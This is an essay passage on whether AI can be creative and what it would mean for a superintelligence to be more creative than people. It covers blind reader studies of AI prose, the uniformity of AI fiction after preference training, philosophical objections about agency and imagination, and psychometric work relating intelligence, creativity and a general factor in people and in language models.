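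The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for models given only instructions are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
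| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than these percentages. For the experts' judgments of quality after fine-tuning, the ratio of 1.87 exaggerates the AI's lead because it divides the AI's odds of winning (58/42) by the human's (42/58). It can easily be misread as a preference of nearly two to one. The experts did prefer the fine-tuned model's writing, but only modestly. The 95 percent confidence interval corresponds to a win rate between about 52 and 63 percent.

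Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 0.67 among experts and 0.12 among general readers. The experts seem to have shared a standard, while the general readers' overall preference for AI seems to combine many different tastes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), examined the reasons people gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how the imagery and syntax served the meaning.

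The task required little invention, because every writer and model received a detailed description of what happens in a real passage by the author and only had to write the prose. The human writers were talented beginners imitating somebody else's voice. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. The study shows that AI can write a page that experts like, but it does not compare AI with the best human writers at their best.

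Chakrabarty and colleagues report a similar result from a much larger test, a 2026 New York Times quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But the blogger mleddy points out in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that an AI chose the human passages, not all of them especially good, and then wrote its own versions. FlowingData (2026) adds that passages this short don't require a writer to stay coherent, and expects people to do better at longer ones for now.

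Some evidence on translation supports that expectation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels. They found it hard to tell which translation was the AI's but still preferred the human ones. The quality of the AI translations also varied more within a book. Translating a novel is easier than inventing one in at least one respect, because the plot already exists.

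With whole short stories, the results depend on what researchers measure. Blind raters in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found human and AI stories about equally good on nine of 11 dimensions, and preferred the AI's on the other two. *StoryScope* (2026) compared how stories are told and found that AI stories explain their themes more and tend to follow a single plot with few loose ends, while human stories jump about in time and vary more in form.

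### Prizes

Literary prizes test whole works against strong competition, but it is often unclear how much of a winning entry a machine wrote. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize had 7,806 entries and five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). An AI detector flagged the Caribbean winner as machine-written. The author denies using AI, and The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the magazine that published the story was still investigating. A detector's result is not proof, so the case is weak evidence of what AI can write.

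Japan's Hoshi award allows entrants to use AI. Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, cites organisers' figures showing that 491 of 2,107 entries in 2026 were partly AI-made and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI in some way. But one of those winners apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, and another extensively rewrote what ChatGPT had produced. In 2022 an entrant made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the only one that won a prize was also the only one written mostly by the entrant.

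In October 2026 three French entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for fiction that people write together with AI. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) noted that the prize did not yet have a jury. Even an excellent winning book would not show how well AI writes by itself.

### Better stories, less variety

A person who reads one AI story cannot tell whether the same model has written a thousand like it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, were among the first to measure this similarity. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

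Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable a story was. The gains were largest for writers who did worst on the divergent association task and almost zero for those who did best. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more like one another.

Software measures how similar whole texts are with the same cosine that the association task uses for single words. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group and multiplied the score by 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores among people working alone spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

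In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for sameness in what models write by themselves. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 percent of these sets of 50, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most wrote that time is a river.

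Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly respond to different requests, so they have little reason to be alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request and found that those with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. Answers in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains unexplained.

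Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly, and found the river in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from newer models and 90.2 percent of the 2,150 original answers that they reanalysed. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers on most other topics would vary more. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might be repetitive too. The researchers tried to collect some for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

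*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study that did include human writers. Plot elements kept recurring when a model wrote several stories, whereas people rarely recreated one another's plots. Given this result and the narrower range of storytelling reported in *StoryScope*, AI fiction is probably more uniform than human fiction, even if similarity scores exaggerate the difference.

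### How training on preferences reduces variety

A language model first learns to predict a vast range of human text. Developers then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by showing people pairs of answers and making the answers they prefer more probable. If a slight majority of people prefer one style, this training can lead the model to use it almost every time.

Suppose a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and 60 percent of raters prefer the river. If a common type of preference training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of the river by

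(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β determines how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. The model then chooses the river 98 percent of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the thief.

The raters' tastes make this worse. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites evidence that raters systematically prefer familiar text, and that the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories come from preference data rather than from the original training texts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Models wrote much less varied stories after being trained as assistants than before. In most cases the larger assistants' stories were less varied than the smaller ones', so greater ability does not seem to bring variety automatically.

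But preference training doesn't always have the same effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 versions of one open model on 15 tasks and found that the same training method produced different amounts of variety depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the texts it is supposed to match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

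Asking for something unusual helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for instance, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers were too unclear to classify. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) tried a more direct fix in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers reset some of these to their state before assistant training. In three families of models, the stories became substantially more varied and remained good. The sameness therefore looks like a side effect of how developers train today's assistants, and a superintelligence need not share it.

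### Would a million copies be more creative?

A developer can run a million copies of a model at once, which might seem to guarantee a very creative group. Whether it does depends on how many different ideas the copies are likely to have. If a writer draws n answers at random from k equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ideas is

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^n).

A group that draws on a stock of 20 ideas can produce at most 20 different ones, even if it gives 1,000 answers or consists of a million copies of the same AI. A group with a stock of 500 ideas will produce about 91 different ones in only 100 answers.

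Models produce a few ideas very often and many others rarely, so running more copies makes the rare ones more likely to appear. If a model produces a particular brilliant idea once in 100,000 attempts, a million copies writing one story each will produce it about ten times. Somebody then has to find those ten stories among the million. At ten minutes a story, one person reading around the clock would need 19 years to finish.

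AI judges could read faster than people, but their taste doesn't yet match people's. The AI judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* rated human stories lower than AI stories on all 11 dimensions, although people saw little difference. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges match people's ratings less well when people disagree, which is common with unusual writing.

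Copies can be more useful when they do different things. Bostrom's collective superintelligence works best on tasks that split into parts, and the 60 or so copies of Claude that worked on the zeros of the zeta function had separate assignments and a reliable way to check results. Copies of a novelist might diverge if each one read different books and kept its own memories for years. People with very similar brains write very different novels, partly because they have lived different lives. None of these experiments gave the copies such different experiences. They show that asking the same model again is a poor substitute for asking another person, and Jiang and colleagues warn that asking a different model may not help much either.

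### Better than the best human writer

If human readers decide what good writing is, a machine could still surpass every human writer. Expert readers would have to prefer its books to the best human ones in blind comparisons of whole works, and still prefer them after rereading and discussing them. That result could support the degree reading, but it would also be compatible with the reach reading, because people can love a book that no human could have written. The evidence so far comes from comparing passages of about a page with the writing of graduate students.

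Rereading matters because great work may make a bad first impression, as Donne's sonnet did on Richards's students. A machine's best poem might do the same. In a fair experiment, readers would spend months learning about both the human and the machine works, then say which they had come to value more.

Blind tests also leave out what readers value about the author. In Porter and Machery's experiment, people rated poems about 0.8 points lower if they believed a machine had written them. In *Know Your Author* (2026), however, labels on short stories made no reliable difference. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon told expert writers that they had preferred AI passages, many of the writers decided that the purpose of writing lay in process and intention rather than in the quality of the text. The result may have biased them toward that view. But if a writer's intention is part of what makes a work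 good, a machine could write a better text than a human without producing a better work.

Works that no human could appreciate are a harder case. People could judge a symphony written in frequencies that only bats can hear by playing it at a lower pitch. But a poem's beauty might depend on noticing its echoes of ten thousand other poems all at once. A person could follow any one of the echoes but never experience the whole. Such a poem might be a masterpiece if value to any sort of reader is enough, but it doesn't count as creative if a work has to be valuable to people. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly would exclude it too, because he ties creative achievement to acceptance by a human community.

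People would then have to take AI critics' word for it. The critics could earn some trust by predicting which difficult human works readers would come to admire after years of study. Agreement among the critics would be much weaker evidence. A million copies of one system would share a single taste, so their praise for a poem would count for little more than one reader's.

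## The objection that machines neither create nor imagine

If readers value a poem partly for what its author meant by it, perhaps nothing a machine writes can be creative, however good it is. Several philosophers think, more generally, that creativity requires the right sort of maker or process, so no output can prove it. On that view, a superintelligence could be better than everyone at producing new and valuable things without being creative.

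### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

Ada Lovelace raised this objection in the 19th century, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, take her to mean that nobody can get more out of a program than its programmer has put in.

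Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine suggest a weaker objection. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided people knew which operations it should perform. So she accepted that its results could be new to everyone, and denied only that it could find the method for itself.

Turing (1950) answered two later versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them. The second is that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, and he thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A critic might attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised,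 but Turing replied that being surprised by another person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

But surprise is very weak evidence of creativity. Turing had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn to predict its replies, yet nobody would call that program creative. His better answer to the objection was that machines might learn. He proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of trying to program an adult mind directly.

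Today's AI is closer to that proposal than to Babbage's engine. The philosopher Langland-Hassan explains in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that developers do not give a neural network explicit rules. Its connections start with random strengths, and training adjusts them over thousands or millions of trials. AlphaGo's developers could not have ordered it to play move 37, because they did not know the move was good. If originating something means finding a method that no programmer supplied, machines already do it. A critic can still object that a network's connections and input fully determine its output, but most scientific accounts of the brain are just as deterministic, and few people conclude from them that humans cannot create.

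### Whether creativity needs an agent

Most current versions of the objection are about agency. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* sets out and then questions the argument that creativity requires agency, that agency is the capacity for intentional action, and that intentional action seems to require mental states, which machines may lack.

Berys Gaut supports the first step with the example of somebody who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a snowboarder whose tracks make a pleasing pattern visible only from high above. The results are new and valuable, but neither person seems creative. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, conclude that a creative thing must come from the right sort of process. They explain that "creative" is a term of praise, and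 people do not earn praise for accidents.

These examples show that creativity cannot be pure luck, but a result may be unintended without being luck. Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The notes harmonise when somebody strums it, and this is no accident, even if the player had no particular harmony in mind. He also cites songwriters who say their best work arrives unplanned. Neil Young, for example, told an interviewer that he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking.

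Young's example is weaker evidence against the agency condition than it seems. He still sits down intending to write a song, and defenders of the condition can accept that he doesn't intend each line. Gaut even thinks creativity requires some ignorance at the start, since a person who follows an exact plan already knows what the result will be and how to get it.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, argue for dropping the condition that creativity requires intention. They point out that its defenders rely on intuitions about how people use the word "creative", while many experts now call AI creative and explicitly deny that it has intentions. Crediting the programmers or users instead does not work well, because none of them can foresee what a large model will produce. They also found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news articles,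 but acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since some of the sentences containing it may deny that AI is creative.

They propose that calling something creative attributes an ability to it. Its internal organisation must enable it to produce new and valuable results repeatedly, and not at random. Intentions are evidence of this ability, since a person who announces a plan and then carries it out probably did not succeed by luck. Repeated success and adjusting when something goes wrong are also evidence. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but writing *Wuthering Heights* took innumerable smaller creative feats, so it can't have been a fluke.

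A machine could supply most of the same evidence, though its explanations of its own work may be unreliable. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written a poem the way it did, its answer described an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB.

The proposal handles the spilled paint case as well as the agency condition does, because nobody would expect the same person to make another masterpiece by accident. It is also more useful for predicting what a machine will do next, and it does not imply that the machine deserves credit. Pearson and colleagues think that calling AI creative expresses approval of what it can do, much as someone might approve of a good tool.

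A superintelligence might still satisfy the agency condition. If intention requires only having goals and choosing actions to reach them, Claude already came close when it assigned work to its subagents and dropped approaches that failed. If intention requires consciousness, nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have it, and Bostrom's definition covers both conscious and unconscious systems.

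### Functional and ontological creativity

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi distinguish two concepts of creativity, one for each side of this dispute. Functionalist creativity depends only on whether the products are new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity also depends on the process, the maker's relationship with its surroundings, and what sort of being the maker is. They think AI agents have functionalist creativity, though not at its highest level, but lack ontological creativity because they have no interest of their own in a task, their experiences have no lasting effect on the underlying model, and they do not act intentionally.

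The lack of lasting learning could make the work itself worse. A composer's tenth symphony can respond to the first nine, and a physicist can spend years learning which approaches fail. A system that starts afresh each time has to rely on notes. But this is a limitation of current designs, and Franceschelli and Musolesi describe continual learning as an active area of research.

Motivation is less clearly necessary for creativity. The psychologist Teresa Amabile found that interest in a task for its own sake tends to help creativity. Gaut replies that outside rewards often work too. The inventor Paul MacCready said he built his prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed the money to pay off debts, and nobody thinks this made the aircraft less creative.

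Franceschelli and Musolesi also doubt that language models can achieve transformational creativity, because a model of human language should stay within human ways of thinking. They allow an exception where later training pushes a model away from what it learned from people, as training on won games or correct proofs does.

### Kelly's argument about acceptance

Sean Dorrance Kelly judges creativity by how a community receives the work rather than by what happens in the maker's mind. His example in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) is the composer Arnold Schoenberg. A riot broke out at a concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913, but his techniques later spread to film scores and jazz. Kelly thinks Schoenberg was creative because he changed what people understood music to be, and because they could find in his work a vision of what the world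 should be. Engineers could easily build a machine whose music sounded as strange now as Schoenberg's did then. But Kelly argues that once listeners knew an algorithm had produced it, they could not properly interpret it as anyone's vision.

He makes a separate argument about mathematics. Suppose a machine announces that it has proved an important theorem. If experts can understand the proof, the machine does not massively surpass them. If they cannot, it has not proved anything, because proving means proving to someone. He concludes that a machine could never be massively more creative than people.

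The first half of the dilemma overlooks the reach reading, on which people might understand an idea well and still never have found it. The second half defines proof by whether people understand it, as De Toffoli and Duede do. Kelly acknowledges that a computer might check a proof that people don't understand, but objects that this would reduce mathematics to a yes or a no. That would be a loss for mathematicians, but it would not make the theorem less true or easier to discover. Kelly also accepts that a community may take generations to recognise creative work, so experts' failure to understand a work now does not settle whether it is creative.

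Suppose a machine invents a new way of composing, and the first audiences walk out. Twenty years later, composers study the method, film scores depend on it, and listeners hear older music differently. The machine would have changed how a community understands its own practice, as Schoenberg did. In 1998 Margaret Boden wrote that the "ultimate vindication" of creativity in AI would be a program whose ideas at first repel people but which then persuades them. Go professionals have already adopted ideas from machines, but Kelly calls Go a "toy domain" because winning settles what counts as good play. He is right that success in Go is poor evidence that a machine could change people's standards.

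Kelly says that if people came to admire a machine in this way, they would have belittled themselves, and the machine would not have surpassed them. But then acceptance by the community is no longer enough, and he excludes the machine because it isn't human. He makes an exception, though, for a machine that persuaded physicists of its ideas as well as Einstein did. People would have to treat it as they would a human being, he says, with the same dignity and moral worth. He thinks the current approach to AI will never lead to such a machine, but that is a prediction about technology, so his argument does not show that a superintelligence could never outrank people by his own standard.

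### What it would take for a machine to imagine

A machine might create without imagining, if the two are separate abilities. It might also imagine in one sense but not another, since picturing something, supposing it and simulating it do not always go together. Someone can picture a bridge in detail, or suppose that it exists, without working out whether it would stay up.

Some AI systems simulate events with a world model, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. A robot that has to push a cup across a cluttered table could use one like this:

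1. The robot tries many actions. It records what its camera shows before and after each one, and gets a reward whenever the cup ends up closer to its destination.
2. One network learns to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, z, which keeps important facts such as where the cup is.
3. Another network, f, learns to predict the next list from the current list and an action a, so that z₁ = f(z₀, a₀). It also learns to predict the reward.
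4. Before the robot moves, its program computes z₀ from the current camera image and predicts z₁ for a possible first action. It feeds z₁ back into the network with a second action to get z₂, and so on, without any new images.
5. The program does this for many sequences of actions and adds up the predicted rewards. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, looks at the table again and repeats the process.

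AlphaGo also looked ahead, but its programmers had given it the rules of Go, so it could compute exactly which position each move would produce. A world model has to learn the rules, and its mistakes accumulate. If each predicted step has an independent 95 percent chance of being accurate enough, a 20-step simulation has only about a 36 percent chance of being accurate enough throughout.

This process most resembles imagination in the sense of simulation. Like the children at Alan Leslie's pretend tea party, the robot's program works out the consequences of something that has not happened. The process also resembles supposition, because the program explores what would follow from an action without recording the action as done. But the program can suppose only what it can express in numbers for positions and pushes, so it cannot pretend, as a child can, that the cup is afraid of falling. Language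 models are more flexible, since they can work from almost any supposition that people can put into words.

Whether the robot has mental images depends on how we define them. The list z is not a picture, although some systems can turn such lists back into pictures. Bence Nanay defines mental imagery as perceptual processing that is not triggered by matching sensory input. Langland-Hassan thinks image generators may meet this definition, because they reuse connections they acquired while learning to tell images apart. A world model that predicts what a camera would show might qualify for a similar reason. If a mental image must also look like something to somebody, neither case is evidence that a machine has one.

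Langland-Hassan suggests that if all creative work comes from imagination, anyone who is confident that a machine's work is creative can infer that the machine imagines. Amy Kind denies that creativity requires imagination. She describes a fictional character, Marisol, who finds an original solution to a hard mathematical problem through steps that feel automatic, without picturing anything. Kind thinks Marisol is creative but need not have used her imagination. Langland-Hassan replies that imagining may itself be automatic and free of images. On either view, a machine can be creative without picturing anything.

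### People who cannot picture things

Real people with aphantasia are a better test than Marisol. They cannot form visual images at will, or can form only very faint ones. Ed Catmull, a computer scientist who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, has aphantasia. So does Glen Keane, who animated the heroine of Disney's *The Little Mermaid*. If Keane can design a character without seeing her in his mind, creativity does not require deliberate visual imagery, even in a visual art.

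People with aphantasia still have some kinds of imagination. Many dream in pictures, and some may have images they are unaware of, which would count as imagery under Nanay's definition. They can also suppose things and plan ahead. Artists with aphantasia therefore show only that someone can make art without one kind of imagining.

Sketching on paper can do some of what mental pictures do. Picasso made 61 sketches for *Guernica*, and researchers have found that sketches and diagrams help more than mental pictures do on complex projects. An artist who cannot picture a face can draw one, look at it and change it. A machine can do the same with its own drafts if it can judge them.

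### Whether the maker's nature limits the work

Someone who accepts all this may still expect a machine's lack of consciousness or intention to weaken its work. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the idea that machines must have a flaw to offset their strengths. They imagine a film made by dodos about humans arriving on Mauritius, in which intelligence gives the humans such existential angst that they freeze and the dodos win. In reality, the humans had no such flaw to offset their advantages.

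Their example concerns a conflict, and it only removes a reason to expect a flaw. Machines may have weaknesses for other reasons, as the sameness of AI fiction and the poor judgments of research proposals suggest. But researchers found those weaknesses by examining what the models produced, and the findings don't depend on whether the models were conscious.

Pearson and colleagues imagine a black box that produces one masterpiece after another but cannot explain its intentions, and they would call it creative. Stokes and Paul would presumably want to know whether there was an agent inside. The two sides could disagree about that, and about who deserved the praise, but still make the same predictions about the next masterpiece. The objection is therefore mostly about how a machine makes things rather than what it makes. It doesn't count against the reach and comprehension readings, which concern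 what a superintelligence would produce and whether people could understand it. It counts against the degree reading only if "more creative" has to mean more than "better at producing new and valuable things".

The exception is work whose value depends on who made it. A machine might describe a war more vividly than any survivor could, but it could not give a survivor's testimony. More intelligence would not help, and most people could not give that testimony either.

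## Is creativity one quantity?

"Better at producing new and valuable things" still assumes that makers can be ranked. If one composer writes more original music and another writes music that people enjoy more, neither is more creative until somebody decides how much each quality counts. Calling a machine more creative than any human seems to require either a single number that ranks all makers or an agreed way of weighting several numbers. The objection is that creativity has no such number or agreed weighting. This is mainly a problem for the degree reading, because the other two readings don't rank makers.

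The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same objection about intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He points out that no scientific measure ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

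Kevin Kelly's second claim is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialised one. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". The first claim on its own would still allow a machine to lead on everything people care about, in which case they may agree that it is ahead, but the second claim rules that out.

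### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

In December 2025, the leading AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether intelligence can be general at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. LeCun said that people only seem general to themselves, and gave chess as an example of how badly they do outside their speciality. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

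*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) responds that what a brain could do with unlimited time is irrelevant, because real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Scott Aaronson's point about exponential search supports this argument. The paper also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which states roughly that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

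For example, suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. Each box has a prize in four of the eight arrangements, and opening one tells the searcher nothing about the others. So every searcher finds one prize on average across the eight arrangements, however cleverly it chooses, and a method that does better in some arrangements must do worse in others.

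The theorem rules out a machine that outperforms people on every possible problem, as long as both sides try the same number of options. But nearly all possible problems are noise. Of all the sequences of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. Physics, music and fiction are full of patterns, and a searcher that knows prizes tend to be in neighbouring boxes will beat one that doesn't. The theorem also compares searchers only by the number of boxes they open, so a faster searcher would find more prizes per hour even in pure noise.

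Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each task. This is a good argument against a system that does every task well, but Bostrom's definition requires only superiority in virtually all domains of interest. Their own goal, AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, is hardly less ambitious than superintelligence, though they expect to achieve it through specialisation.

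### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for intelligence in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
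- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits (bits), of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, a weighted sum of its results everywhere.

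The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to simulate counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes a 20-bit program. Without some such weighting, the sum would be infinite for many agents, and there is a reasonable case for favouring simplicity. But the weighting is still a choice, and it depends on a less obvious choice of programming language, which affects how long each program is.

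Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, while another earns 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. In one language, describing A takes 10 bits and describing B takes 12, so A counts four times as much. With only these two environments, the first agent wins by 4 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.8 to 4 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.0. In another language, A takes 12 bits and B takes 10, so the second agent wins by 3.5 to 1.7 with the same rewards. A program that translates between two languages limits how much their weights can differ, but a 100-bit translator still allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about 10^30.

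The measure therefore shows that a single scale is possible, but that the ranking depends on the weights. It is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute K for every environment. Applying it to creativity raises a further problem, because the formula takes the rewards as given and so can't help decide how much reward a good novel deserves.

### Intelligence and creativity in people

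Whether one number summarizes several abilities well is partly an empirical question. If people who do well on one test usually do well on the others, an overall score loses little information. Psychologists study this with factor analysis and related methods, which look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people.

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests rise together, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Such a factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

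(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If g explains 50 percent of the variation in scores on ten tests, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.44. Kevin Kelly is therefore wrong if he means that human mental abilities are unrelated, but g leaves half the variation unexplained. Psychologists also disagree about whether g causes people's performance or only summarises it, as a share index summarises prices without causing them.

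Creativity is only loosely connected with this factor. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average of 0.25. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when people took the tasks under test conditions, were told to be creative and were scored for originality. If the relationship is linear and scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means that people with an IQ of 130 would on average reach about the 69th percentile in divergent thinking. The connection with creative achievement is weaker still. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found an average correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, with stronger effects in science than in the arts.

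Measurement error makes such correlations look smaller than they are. Gerwig and colleagues mention one study that corrected for it statistically and found a correlation of 0.63 between general intelligence and creative thinking. So the low averages don't show that the two are nearly independent, but they also don't support the idea that a very intelligent mind must be equally outstanding in creativity.

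The threshold hypothesis would be a bigger problem for that idea. It holds that intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120. If this were true of minds in general, extra intelligence would not make a superintelligence any more creative than a bright person. Jauk and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2013 and found a threshold for creative potential, which they measured with idea-generation tasks, but none for creative achievement.

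The largest recent test found no change in the relationship between IQ and creativity at an IQ of 120. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, gave 9,358 students in Hong Kong a reasoning test and the alternate uses task. The correlation between the scores was only 0.123. The best single breakpoint was at an IQ of about 102, above which each extra IQ point went with about a quarter as many additional ideas as below it. However, the researchers counted ideas without rating their originality. The students also came from an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of about 120, so the study is a poor guide to the general population.

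Results from very able people count more strongly against a threshold. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe more than 2,300 people who had scored in the top 1 percent on university entrance tests by the age of 13. Over 25 years later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a scientific or literary publication. More ability therefore went with more achievement even among people well above the supposed threshold. High intelligence may still be only one of several requirements for creativity. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, conclude from eight studies of 12,255 people that it is necessary but not sufficient.

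The kind of ability also matters. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 gifted people who took tests of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability as adolescents. Of these, 160 had a patent or a scholarly publication by the age of 48. Those who published in the humanities and related fields had tended to be stronger in verbal than in spatial ability, while the patent holders showed the opposite pattern. The three test scores accounted for 18 percent of the variation in which sort of creative work people did, which is impressive for tests taken 35 years earlier, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

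Psychologists have long debated whether creativity is general or specific to domains. Questionnaires about creative activities usually separate visual art, writing, humour, science and everyday problem-solving, with moderate correlations between them. A good poet may therefore be a little more inventive than average at engineering, but not necessarily good at it. Part of this separation may arise because human lives are short, and somebody who spends 20 years learning to write poetry cannot spend the same years learning to design bridges. Developers can train one model on both subjects, or train two copies, so the human pattern may not carry over to machines.

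### One factor in AI models

Researchers can apply the same analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. The first results conflicted. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2023 analysis of 29 models found several factors, including comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a dominant general factor in 2024. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, with some extra links between tests of similar content. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor among 156 models, and Krakauer finds one across tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

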